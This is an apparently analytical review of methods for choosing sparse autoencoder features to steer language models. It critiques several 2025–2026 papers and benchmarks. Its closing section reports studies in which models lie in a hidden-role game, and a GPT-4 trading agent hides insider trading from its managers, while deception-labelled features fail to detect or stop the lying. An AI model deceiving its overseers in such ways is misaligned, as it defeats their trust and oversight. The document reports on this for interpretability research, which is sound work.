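The leaderboard also has a new SAE entry from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, with a score of 0.508. AxBench had chosen features either by their labels or by the texts on which they fire, and neither method accounts for a feature's effect on the output. AxBench's low SAE scores could therefore mean that the dictionaries have few features that steer well, or that such features exist but neither method found them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes the low scores at least partly to feature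 selection, as do Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. The new entry uses the same kind of dictionary but keeps only features with a high output score.

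## Choosing features by what they do to the output

The direct way to choose a feature for steering is to change it and see what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, turns this test into a score that needs no label or example texts. Choosing features by this score improves steering, though by less than the paper's comparison with AxBench suggests.

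### The input score and the output score

Both of the paper's scores start from the tokens that a feature's decoder direction raises most, the kind of list that Neuronpedia shows for each feature. Arad and colleagues compute the list with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's last step directly to the direction:

$$\ell(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

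Here LN is the model's final normalisation, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The set $L$ contains the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

The input score measures whether the feature fires on these same tokens. The researchers took between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ stands for those tokens, then

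$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in L\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether the feature makes the model produce the tokens. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest feature activation on that prompt. They then find the token in $L$ that the model ranks highest as the next word. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

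$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank term hardly affects the output score. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank below 100th out of Gemma 2's about 256,000 tokens, because every token above it is at least as probable. So the score is practically the rise in the probability of one of the feature's top tokens.

Neither formula includes the concept the analyst is looking for. Feature 12748, for example, has a deception label, but its top output tokens are strings of computer code, so it could get a high output score by making the model write code. A high score is therefore evidence that the feature controls the output, but the analyst still has to check that its effect matches the concept.

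### Why a feature can have one score without the other

The paper describes a layer-8 feature that fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Under strong steering with this feature, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to carry information about the current word, which later layers use to predict the next one. A label such as "the word primary" would therefore be correct, but steering with the feature would not produce that word.

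The opposite example is a layer-22 feature with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are all forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, the model generated a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at a higher one it only repeated the word. A feature like this probably fires on words that come before "hair", such as "her". A label based on the texts where it fires might not mention hair, and a search for "hair" would then miss the feature.

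Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. An analyst who wants to steer should therefore be wary of a search result from an early layer, even if its label fits well.

The logit lens is known to work poorly in early layers, so some of the low output scores there may come from bad token lists. The paper argues that many early features have sensible lists, as their high input scores show. This only partly answers the objection, because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. A layer-0 feature for "primary" would point towards the vector for that word, so the logit lens would return "primary" whatever the feature does in later layers.

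A few features have high input and output scores but can still steer badly. One layer-18 feature has "contact" as its top token, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another feature, for "missions", produced "statement". "Lenses" and "statement" are further down their features' lists of 20 tokens, so they count towards the output score even though the analyst would not have wanted either.

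### How much filtering improves steering

In the first test, the researchers steered with each feature on 50 short openings such as "Once upon a time," and counted how many of the next 20 tokens were in the feature's set $L$. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Removing features with output scores below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them and raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Keeping only features from later layers gave an average of about 0.8, so filtering by output score does more than select those features.

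This test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens. It shows that an effect on one token after one prompt carries over to longer texts and other prompts, but it doesn't show whether the feature expresses the concept in its label.

AxBench is a more independent check because its judge compares each response with the label. Arad and colleagues ran their filter on 1,000 concept-feature pairs from layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They copied the other methods' scores from AxBench.

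| Steering method | Run | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | new | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | new | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | new | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE | AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Difference-in-means | AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | AxBench | 0.777 | 0.764 |
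| Prompting | AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement by comparing its filtered features with AxBench's SAE scores. Over the paper's own unfiltered run, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31, so most of the difference from AxBench at layer 31 was present before filtering.

The paper suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge explain the higher unfiltered scores. The judge was also Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini. A change in the scoring may matter even more. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averages over responses. According to the new paper's appendix, Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over five responses and then took the harmonic mean, which can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose two responses express the concept but ignore the request,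 three answer the request without the concept, and all five are fluent. AxBench's method gives 0. Arad and colleagues' method gives average ratings of 0.8, 1.2 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.16.

The filtered average also covers fewer concepts, because the filtered SAE was scored only on those whose feature passed, while the other methods were scored on all of them. Since no score is negative, the unfiltered average is at least the filtered average times the share of concepts kept. That share is therefore at most 0.293/0.546, or 54%, at layer 20, and at most 82% at layer 31. For the remaining concepts, the analyst has no feature to use but can still use prompting.

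If the table is correct, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reach 87% of its score at layer 20. (The paper says they reach 90.7% of the best method, but this figure matches LoRA.) The leaderboard's score of 0.508 is the average of the two layers at the strictest threshold. Prompting still scores about twice as high. Nobody reran difference-in-means with the new instructions, judge and scoring, so it is unclear whether the filtered features would beat it on the same concepts.

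### Interpretable dictionaries are only slightly better for steering

An output test would add little if good labels went together with good steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this link across 90 SAEs. They trained 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

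They measured interpretability with detection scoring, using 15 excerpts to write each label and 14 others to test it. They measured steering with AxBench's procedure. Each SAE's two scores are averages over the same 100 features.

They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. The correlation was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear correlation in the two densest groups.

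These figures can help someone choose between dictionaries, but an analyst with a page of search results has to choose between features of one dictionary. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether better-labelled features steer better within a single SAE. Paulo and colleagues came closer to answering this when they found that features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

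Wang and colleagues also propose a selection rule of their own, which measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, then

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{(j)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}$$

They used $k=1$, so the change is measured only for the most likely token. If steering raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. The rule selects the features with the largest changes in either direction, regardless of which token becomes more likely, so it is even less related to the label than the output score is.

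Without selection, the average steering score on the three models ranged from 0.133 to 0.171. Selecting by output score raised the range to 0.233 to 0.292, and the new rule raised it to 0.289 to 0.399. The paper reports a 52.52% gain over selecting by output score, but its averages imply about 30%. The larger figure might be an average of the percentage gains of individual SAEs.

Even 30% may be too high. For each SAE, the researchers formed several subsets, some with only one feature from each end of the ranking, tested them on AxBench and kept the best. A subset chosen by its steering score tends to do worse on new concepts. The output-score method had to use subsets of the same size, which may not have been the best size for it.

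After selection, the rank correlation with interpretability fell to −0.069, and Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. But they measured this correlation using each SAE's percentage gain, not its final steering score. An SAE that steers badly to begin with can easily show a large percentage gain, so the more interpretable SAEs may still steer better after selection.

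### Why correlation with a concept does not fix the effect

Example-based selection doesn't use labels, but it still scores features by how closely their activation tracks the concept or behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why such scores can be a poor guide to interventions.

In the simplest example, two features always fire together at the same strength, but only the second influences the output. A regression of the output on the first feature gives a slope of 1, yet changing that feature alone has no effect. More natural texts of the same kind would not reveal this, because the two features always fire together in those too. Similarly, a feature for courtroom vocabulary might correlate with lying in a set of trial transcripts without influencing whether the model lies.

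The output can also respond nonlinearly to a feature's activation. Suppose the probability of an answer is flat at low activations, rises steeply in the middle and is flat again at high ones. If some texts have low activations and the rest have high ones, the regression slope is clearly positive, but a small change in activation on any of these texts changes the probability by almost nothing.

Where a feature fires in the text also matters. If a feature never fires on the last token, a regression that uses only that token's activations predicts no effect from removing it, even if the feature influences the answer through earlier tokens.

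Guo and colleagues also prove that natural texts only show how a model responds to the kinds of variation they contain. Steering usually pushes the activations in a direction outside that variation, so two models could agree on every observed text and still respond differently to steering, even with opposite signs. In the study's data, over 99.9% of the typical steering direction was outside the observed variation. This share is so high partly because each group had at most 11 prompts, which can cover at most 10 of the thousands of dimensions.

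With access to the model's internals, researchers can estimate the effect directly. If $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations, the attribution score is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and takes one backward pass per prompt to compute. When steering with a feature, $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ is a fixed multiple of the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$.

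The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. For each task, Guo and colleagues picked the ten features with the largest regression coefficients, then steered with each on new prompts. The median size of the coefficients was about 130 to 400 times that of the measured effects, depending on the model. The coefficients had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of feature–task pairs. The attribution score had the right sign for all 380 pairs, and its median size was within about 0.1% of that of the measured effects.

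The perfect record is limited evidence because the steering steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. At that scale, the measured effect is almost the gradient by definition. A step as large as the feature's maximum activation is a better test. At that size, the attribution score still had the right sign for 93% to 98% of pairs, compared with 50% to 76% for the coefficient. At five times the maximum, the score was off by more than half its own size for 39% to 60% of pairs. Steering often requires strengths beyond a feature's natural range, so an attribution score can suggest candidates but can't replace a test at the intended strength.

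Noise alone could explain the overall rate of wrong signs. When Guo and colleagues simulated coefficients and attribution scores that differed only by noise, the signs disagreed in nearly half the cases. Better evidence of real disagreement comes from the 80 pairs in which both values differed significantly from zero, 22 of which had opposite signs. The two values also differed in size by far more than noise would produce.

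The rankings were also poor, which matters even to an analyst who only wants to rank features and can ignore the gap in size. In 28 combinations of a model and a task, the researchers checked how often each method ranked the most effective feature first, with effects measured at a step of one maximum activation. The attribution score did so in 16, the regression coefficient in 1 and a statistical test of feature importance in 3, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance. All the candidates had already passed the statistical test, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the test finds candidates in a whole dictionary.

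*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, for several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice. SAEs often split one concept over several features, and the paper finds that features whose directions are close to a trained probe's tend to steer about equally well. It suggests adding these neighbours to the selection.

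### Effects that change with the context

The output score depends on a single prompt, which may not be enough because a feature's effect can vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts where it was active, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared the changes in the scores of the output tokens. In all three kinds of SAE they tested, few features had effects that pointed in a consistent direction.

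They distinguish value-like features, which carry fixed information such as the country of a city, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Value-like features more often had effects with a simple structure, though usually with several directions instead of one. Pointer-like features had mostly diffuse effects, as expected if the output depends on which word the model has to copy.

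Choosing features by output score could work poorly for concepts such as deception. A feature that made the model lie would have to raise the probability of a different false answer for each question, so no fixed list of 20 tokens would describe its effect. It might get a low output score, while a feature that makes the model write the word "lie" would get a high one. Nobody has tested this prediction. Hoang and colleagues removed features instead of adding them, so their results apply to steering only indirectly.

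### What output-based selection costs and whether it needs a label

Arad and colleagues needed about 6 seconds per feature to compute the output score on one graphics processor. At that rate, scoring ten search results takes about a minute. Scoring a whole dictionary would take about 27 hours for 16,000 features, about nine days for 131,000, and more than six years for the 34 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Full steering tests take much longer per feature. Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours to test 100 features, and paid about 5 dollars in fees for the judge.

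Given how much compute output scores take, the obvious procedure is to search by label and score only the top results. This can show that a feature lacks the expected effect, but it misses features with unexpected labels. Even with a score for every feature, the analyst would have to find the concept among thousands of effective features, because the score isn't specific to any concept. Searching the lists of output tokens instead of the labels would find the "hair" feature, but a search for "deception" would mostly return features that make the model use words about deception.

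Attribution scores don't require labels, because a single gradient gives an estimate of every dictionary feature's effect on the output. However, the analyst has to provide prompts and an output to measure. For a question about a capital city, the output is the city's name. For deception, someone has to decide which answers count as lies, and one token may not capture a lie that is a whole sentence.

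Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, describes a way to find features for a concept in SDXL, a model that generates images. The method marks where an object appears in sample images and ranks features by how much more they fire there than on other objects. It then looks for the smallest set of features with which a simple classifier can still recognise the object, and uses classifiers to set the steering strength. The search generates no new images, and Baker estimates that it needs about 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some alternatives. After the search, the method tests whether the selected features can add the object to an image or remove it.

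ESSI relies on detection to select features, as does SAE-A, which did not improve steering in AxBench. A version of ESSI for language models would therefore depend heavily on the final output test.

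## Relabelling features with tagged forum posts

Feature labels usually come from a language model, but people have already labelled a great deal of text by topic. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, users tag each post with its subjects, such as baseball or alcohol. In *Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen use these tags as labels for SAE features. When they steer with the features that match a tag best, the scores come close to AxBench's score for LoRA fine-tuning. This is good evidence that some features can steer a model towards the topic in their label, but much weaker evidence that an analyst could find such a feature for a concept they choose.

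### Matching features to tags

The pipeline treats each feature as a simple classifier. It runs forum posts through the model and predicts that a post has a given tag if the feature's activation is above a threshold. For example, a baseball feature should activate on posts tagged "baseball" and stay at zero on most others. The pipeline scores each feature-tag pair by how well these predictions match the users' tags, using the threshold that gives the highest score.

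Jørgensen and Hansen ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of tag and feature. They then used each tag as the label for its feature. They did this for 11 forums at layers 17 and 32 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and had 131,000 features, of which about ten are active on an average token.

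### Why rare tags need a calibrated score

The score is a version of F1, which combines precision and recall. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), ordinary F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Ordinary F1 depends on how common the tag is. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, and a feature fires on 60% of the posts with a tag and 1% of those without it. If 1,000 posts have the tag, there are 600 true positives, 400 false negatives and 90 false positives, so F1 is 0.71. If only 100 posts have it, there are 60 true positives, 40 false negatives and 99 false positives, so F1 drops to 0.46, even though the feature is equally good at telling the posts apart. Since pairs with different tags are ranked together for the same 50 places, ordinary F1 would favour common tags.

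Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed a correction for problems such as fraud detection, where the share of positives can change a lot from one day to the next. They reweight the false positives so that the score is what it would be if positives made up a fixed share $\pi_0$ of the data:

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi\,(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

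Here $\pi$ is the actual share. With $\pi_0 = 0.01$, the feature in the example scores 0.46 for both tags.

The value of $\pi_0$ also affects which threshold scores best. When $\pi_0$ is low, false positives reduce the score more, so the best threshold is higher. Jørgensen and Hansen found that a $\pi_0$ of 0.5 worked badly and that a low value helped a great deal. In their simulation, activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for posts without the tag and 2 for posts with it. A threshold of 1 catches 84% of the tagged posts. It scores 0.84 when $\pi_0$ is 0.5, but only 0.10 when $\pi_0$ is 0.01. At 0.01, a threshold of 2.5 scores 0.32, even though it catches only 31% of the tagged posts.

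Their explanation is that users leave out a fitting tag more often than they add a wrong one. For example, a post tagged "PhD" and "applications" might briefly mention Europe. If a Europe feature fires on that post, it counts as a false positive even though the feature is right. Jørgensen and Hansen still give false positives more weight, because they assume that a brief mention produces a weaker signal than a post mainly about Europe, so a high threshold can separate the two.

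Siblini and colleagues also advise against calibrating metrics to a positive share of 0.5 when positives are rare, and recommend a value close to the true share. On four very imbalanced datasets, the metrics they calibrated to 0.5 ranked classifiers more like AUROC than like the original metrics.

The minimum of 50 posts per tag makes a good match by chance practically impossible. If a tag had only two posts, a feature that fires at random on 1% of posts would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on both, so a dictionary of 131,000 such features would contain about 13 that did.

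This minimum may have mattered more than the calibration. When Jørgensen and Hansen required only 20 posts, ordinary F1 gave poor results. After they raised the minimum to 50, ordinary F1 also seemed to work well, and they suspect the higher minimum was the reason. Calibration still makes scores comparable between tags, but it may not be necessary for good steering.

### Steering towards the tags

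Jørgensen and Hansen tested steering with AxBench's ratings, using the tag as the concept. On several forums, the selected features scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, roughly 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. They also steered with 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia labels as the concepts, and these scored about as poorly as the SAE features did in AxBench.

The result for random features helps explain the higher scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, where even unfiltered features reached 0.293 and 0.387. Arad and colleagues changed both the judge and how they averaged the ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen kept GPT-4o mini as the judge and got scores close to AxBench's, so those changes probably caused the higher scores.

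Feature steering still scored lower than prompting, which scored about 1.07 on this model in AxBench. Prompting also did clearly better with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simpler labels better. This is plausible, since "dinosaur" is much easier to write about than "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

Other methods might also benefit from simple labels, so the comparison with LoRA is doubtful. AxBench's LoRA score comes from its own 500 concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the tags. If LoRA improves on easy topics as prompting did, the features may again score well below it. Difference-in-means is an even more obvious omission, because the tagged posts already provide the texts it needs. Its AxBench scores on this model, 0.322 and 0.158, are lower than those of the best forums, but they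 are for harder concepts and for layers 20 and 31.

The paper's title, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, is therefore too strong. In the abstract, Jørgensen and Hansen claim only that SAEs can perform close to AxBench's LoRA score. SAEs outperform difference-in-means if one accepts the old scores, but they don't outperform prompting, the simplest baseline.

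Another possible objection is that the judge may recognise short, simple labels more easily, which would raise the features' ratings without any improvement in steering. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that only the concept rating depends on the label. On that rating, the selected features mostly closed the gap with prompting, while random features with Neuronpedia labels did not. Easier labels should have raised prompting's rating too, leaving the gap in place. This is a reasonable argument, but the gap would also shrink if prompting already scored close to the maximum of 2.

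If the concept ratings are nearly equal, most of the remaining difference must come from fluency and how well the response answers the request. In one example, a user asks for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model, steered with the "China" feature, recommends the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The response gets a 2 for the concept but a 0 for the instruction, so its overall score is 0. The "alcohol" feature does less harm. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answers correctly, then adds a reminder to drink responsibly, and scores 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and they don't expect it to be as useful as prompting in production.

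### Better features or better labels?

The pipeline both selects features and relabels them, and either step could explain the higher scores. To find out how much selection contributes, Jørgensen and Hansen compared the selected features with random ones, using the old Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features steered better, even without the output-score filter. A good part of the improvement must therefore come from leaving out unsuitable features.

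AxBench sampled its concepts from long lists of labels, so its average of 0.165 includes many features that don't correspond to any topic a person would use as a tag. The average is a fair estimate for a feature picked at random from such a list, but the best features in the dictionary can be much better.

The selected features may also have had more accurate labels to begin with. A feature that fires on baseball posts and little else should be easy for a language model to describe, so its Neuronpedia label was probably already right. The comparison doesn't separate features with a stronger effect on the output from features whose effect is easier to name. In either case, an analyst can't tell which features are good from the label text alone, because both groups had labels from the same source.

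Removing the output-score filter lowered the scores only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen find this surprising, since a feature can track a topic without making the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by contrast, the strictest filter nearly doubled the average score at layer 20. Perhaps most features that match a tag well would pass the filter anyway.

It is also surprising given AxBench, where SAE-A chose features by how well they detected a concept and steered no better than the label-matched features. One likely reason for the difference is that SAE-A had to pick a feature for each of the 500 concepts, however vague, while the tag pipeline can discard any tag without a good match. Another likely reason is the texts used to choose the features. In AxBench, a feature could do well by distinguishing GPT-4o mini's writing from Gemma's. Posts on one forum are more alike in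 style and genre, so a feature has to rely more on the topic. No experiment has compared the two explanations.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tried denser dictionaries and found that they steered about as well. They contrast this with Wang and colleagues' finding that the link between interpretability and steering was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared rankings of whole SAEs, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well a few selected features steer.

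### Errors by the judge

Jørgensen and Hansen list responses that GPT-4o mini rated 0 for the concept despite clear signs of it. With a "Spain" feature, the response was a code example with a comment in Spanish. With a "cavalry" feature, a response meant to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" included a horse. With a "training" feature, the response was a drawing of a house made out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. A fourth response calculated a tip in gold and silver medals.

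Correcting these ratings would change only one of the four overall scores: the horse example would go from 0 to 1 or 1.2. The other three responses also got a 0 for fluency or for the instruction, so their overall score would still be 0. The judge made a similar error in another set of examples, where an "ornithology" feature made the model describe Walt Disney as a plain-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this response a 0 for the concept. With a 2, its overall score would have been 1.2.

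Some of these errors are partly due to the tags. Tags are short because the forum supplies the rest of their meaning, and the pipeline drops that context when it turns them into labels. "Training" has an obvious meaning on a fitness forum, but the judge gets only the word, and few people would connect it with "hypertrophy" without context.

The judge can also score responses too highly. In one test, the prompt was to name a YouTube channel for people applying to graduate school. With a "dinosaur" feature, the model suggested names such as "Dino Pals" and "Fossil Hunters", and the judge gave these answers full marks for following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen also asked Danish bachelor students to rate responses. The students gave higher scores than GPT-4o mini on some of the ratings, but the small trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

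### A disagreement about steering strength

Wu and colleagues say that they chose the steering strength in AxBench "independently for every concept", contrary to Jørgensen and Hansen's claim that AxBench used one strength for all features. A single strength would have made many features too weak or too strong, which would easily explain the low SAE scores.

AxBench also multiplied each setting by the feature's own maximum activation, so even the same setting meant a different strength for each feature. For the SAE features, it took these maxima from Neuronpedia. Using maxima measured on its own texts instead lowered the average score only from 0.165 to 0.152. AxBench's choice of strength was noisy, but describing it as a single strength for all features appears to be a mistake.

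### Searching for a concept chosen in advance

An analyst usually starts with a concept and looks for a feature, whereas the pipeline compares all pairs of tags and features and keeps the tags that have a good feature. It might keep "baseball" but not "refusal", and the average score of the kept pairs doesn't show how well the best refusal feature would work. The minimum of 50 posts also favours popular subjects. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that these subjects may also be more common in the SAE's training data, which would make the SAE more likely to have learned features for them.

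The analyst could run the pipeline for a single tag if a suitable one exists. This should work quite well for topics, but behaviours are harder. A post tagged "lying" is probably a sincere question about lying, so a feature that matches the tag would detect the subject and might not activate on an actual lie.

One could also skip the dictionary and compute a difference-in-means direction from the tagged posts. Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, replied to the paper in June 2026 with a joke song about the field, *Methodological disaster zone*. In his notes to the lyrics, he complains that supervision keeps being added to SAE research, whose main selling point is that it needs none. The tag pipeline is openly supervised. Potts estimates that retraining Gemma Scope would cost over 200,000 dollars in computing time, and argues that thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models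 can be cheaper than one large SAE. An individual analyst can download Gemma Scope for free, but would still have to show that the selected feature works better than a direction computed from the same posts.

Jørgensen and Hansen see more promise for SAEs in research. If steering with a feature produces the topic in its label, they are reassured that the label is the ground truth and not an accident of the dataset. Experiments on a small Qwen model in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) suggest more caution. Analysts usually test a label by steering with one feature at one typical strength. The study also varied the strength, steered with several features together and tried random directions, and found that these tests can change the label. The findings also held on Gemma 2 2B. A successful steering test is therefore good evidence for a label at the strength used, but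 the label may not hold at other strengths.

It is also unclear how much the trained dictionary contributes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run this comparison. With 131,000 features to choose from, their pipeline might also find 50 good pairs in a partly random dictionary, in which case their result would be mostly due to the tags and the selection.

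The good results also come from a single model. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from the public Llama Scope collection, and could not steer the model well.

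## Deception-labelled features while models lie

A feature labelled "deception" might fire on text about deception, on text in which someone deceives, or on both. Making a model lie and recording which features fire can help show which. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game that rewards lying. Most of the deception-labelled features they checked did not fire while Gemma 2 lied, and turning such features down did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. The experiments are small and lack some important controls, but the result is expected given how language models write labels.

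### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the party game Secret Hitler. In their main version, three players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader, whose role only the other Fascist knows. The Leader wins by becoming president within ten rounds.

The model writes only one speech. Its prompt assigns it the role of Fascist Leader and includes a transcript of the first five rounds and part of the sixth. In the transcript, three players nominate the model for president. One player asks whether the model is a Fascist or a Liberal and warns that silence will count as a confession. Another demands a direct answer. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody can check a claim, and the new president may pardon offenders. A speech counts as deceptive if the model claims to belong to the wrong faction.

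All 38 models lied at least once, but a model that lies in only 20% of trials still has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and give no confidence intervals. With the standard exact 95% interval, two lies in two trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 16%, and 30 in 30 with a rate as low as 88%. The researchers had no compute budget, lost some records when a hosting service closed, and describe their findings as preliminary.

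Some of the lies could be mistakes. The main prompt includes an example turn that says "You are Player C, a Liberal" and only later assigns the role of Fascist Leader, so a weak model might mistake the example's faction for its own. However, a version about snails and slugs omits the example, and all six models that played it lied at least once. In the main version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it was the Fascist Leader and could lie because the system had no way to check.

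The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the game can't be used to measure how often models lie without encouragement. This matters less for testing features, which only requires clear lies.

### Deception labels in Gemma 2

The researchers searched the Gemma Scope labels for keywords such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood", then checked whether the matching features fired in games where Gemma 2 had lied.

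| Feature | Label | Activity in deceptive games |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | fired reliably |
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | mostly silent |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | mostly silent |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | mostly silent |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | mostly silent |

The same four features also did not activate on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, used inside information and hid this from its managers.

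Some features would not be expected to fire here, such as a feature for misinformation in the news when the model is playing a party game. The two features with general deception labels are the important cases, because an analyst who wanted a lie detector would probably pick one of them.

The secrecy feature may not be a better choice. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't compare deceptive speeches with honest ones, and the whole game is about hidden roles, so the feature might fire just as often when an honest player speaks. In that case, its AUROC as a lie detector would be about 0.5. Steering Claude 3 Sonnet with Anthropic's secrecy feature led the model to plan a lie, but this doesn't show that secrecy features detect lies.

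It is also unclear which tokens the researchers examined. The full prompt uses the word "deception" several times, so a feature for the topic should fire there even if it is inactive during the speech. If it was inactive on the prompt too, its label is wrong even as a description of the topic. An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", but this may only mean that the keyword search kept returning them.

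### Steering Llama 3.3 70B

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran the steering test on the snails and slugs version, which has no political content. The model leads the slugs and wins by passing as a snail. The researchers adjusted features on a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, where −1 suppresses a feature completely and +1 raises it to the maximum.

They tried more than 100 hand-picked features. In the abstract, they call them all "deception-related", but an appendix shows that some concerned identity and reporting. Llama still claimed to be a snail when they suppressed any single deception-labelled feature. With "tactical deception and misdirection methods", it lied at −1 and +1. With "deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied at −1 and became incoherent at +1.

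As a comparison, they suppressed a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", and the model stopped mentioning bananas, so the dashboard worked at least for a topic.

The banana test is less similar to the deception test than it appears. A banana feature is presumably active when the model is about to write about bananas, so suppressing it removes something. But if a deception feature is inactive during a lie, clamping it to zero changes nothing. The steering failure may therefore reflect the same inactivity seen in Gemma 2, which would make the two results less independent than they seem. Recording Llama's activations during the lies would settle this. If −1 pushes a feature below zero, the test is stronger, because it changes the activations even where the feature was inactive.

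Three exceptions deserve attention:

- Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but the text became much less coherent.
- Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to the maximum made the model confess, in the style of a public apology.
- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to the maximum made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest. No other feature did this.

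The feature for articles and linking words may be relevant to honesty but missed by a label search, because nobody looking for honesty would search for that label. But it may just have shifted the model into a formal style in which apologies are common. The trickery feature shows that a feature with a deception label can affect lying, though it did so in only one direction and apparently in a few trials.

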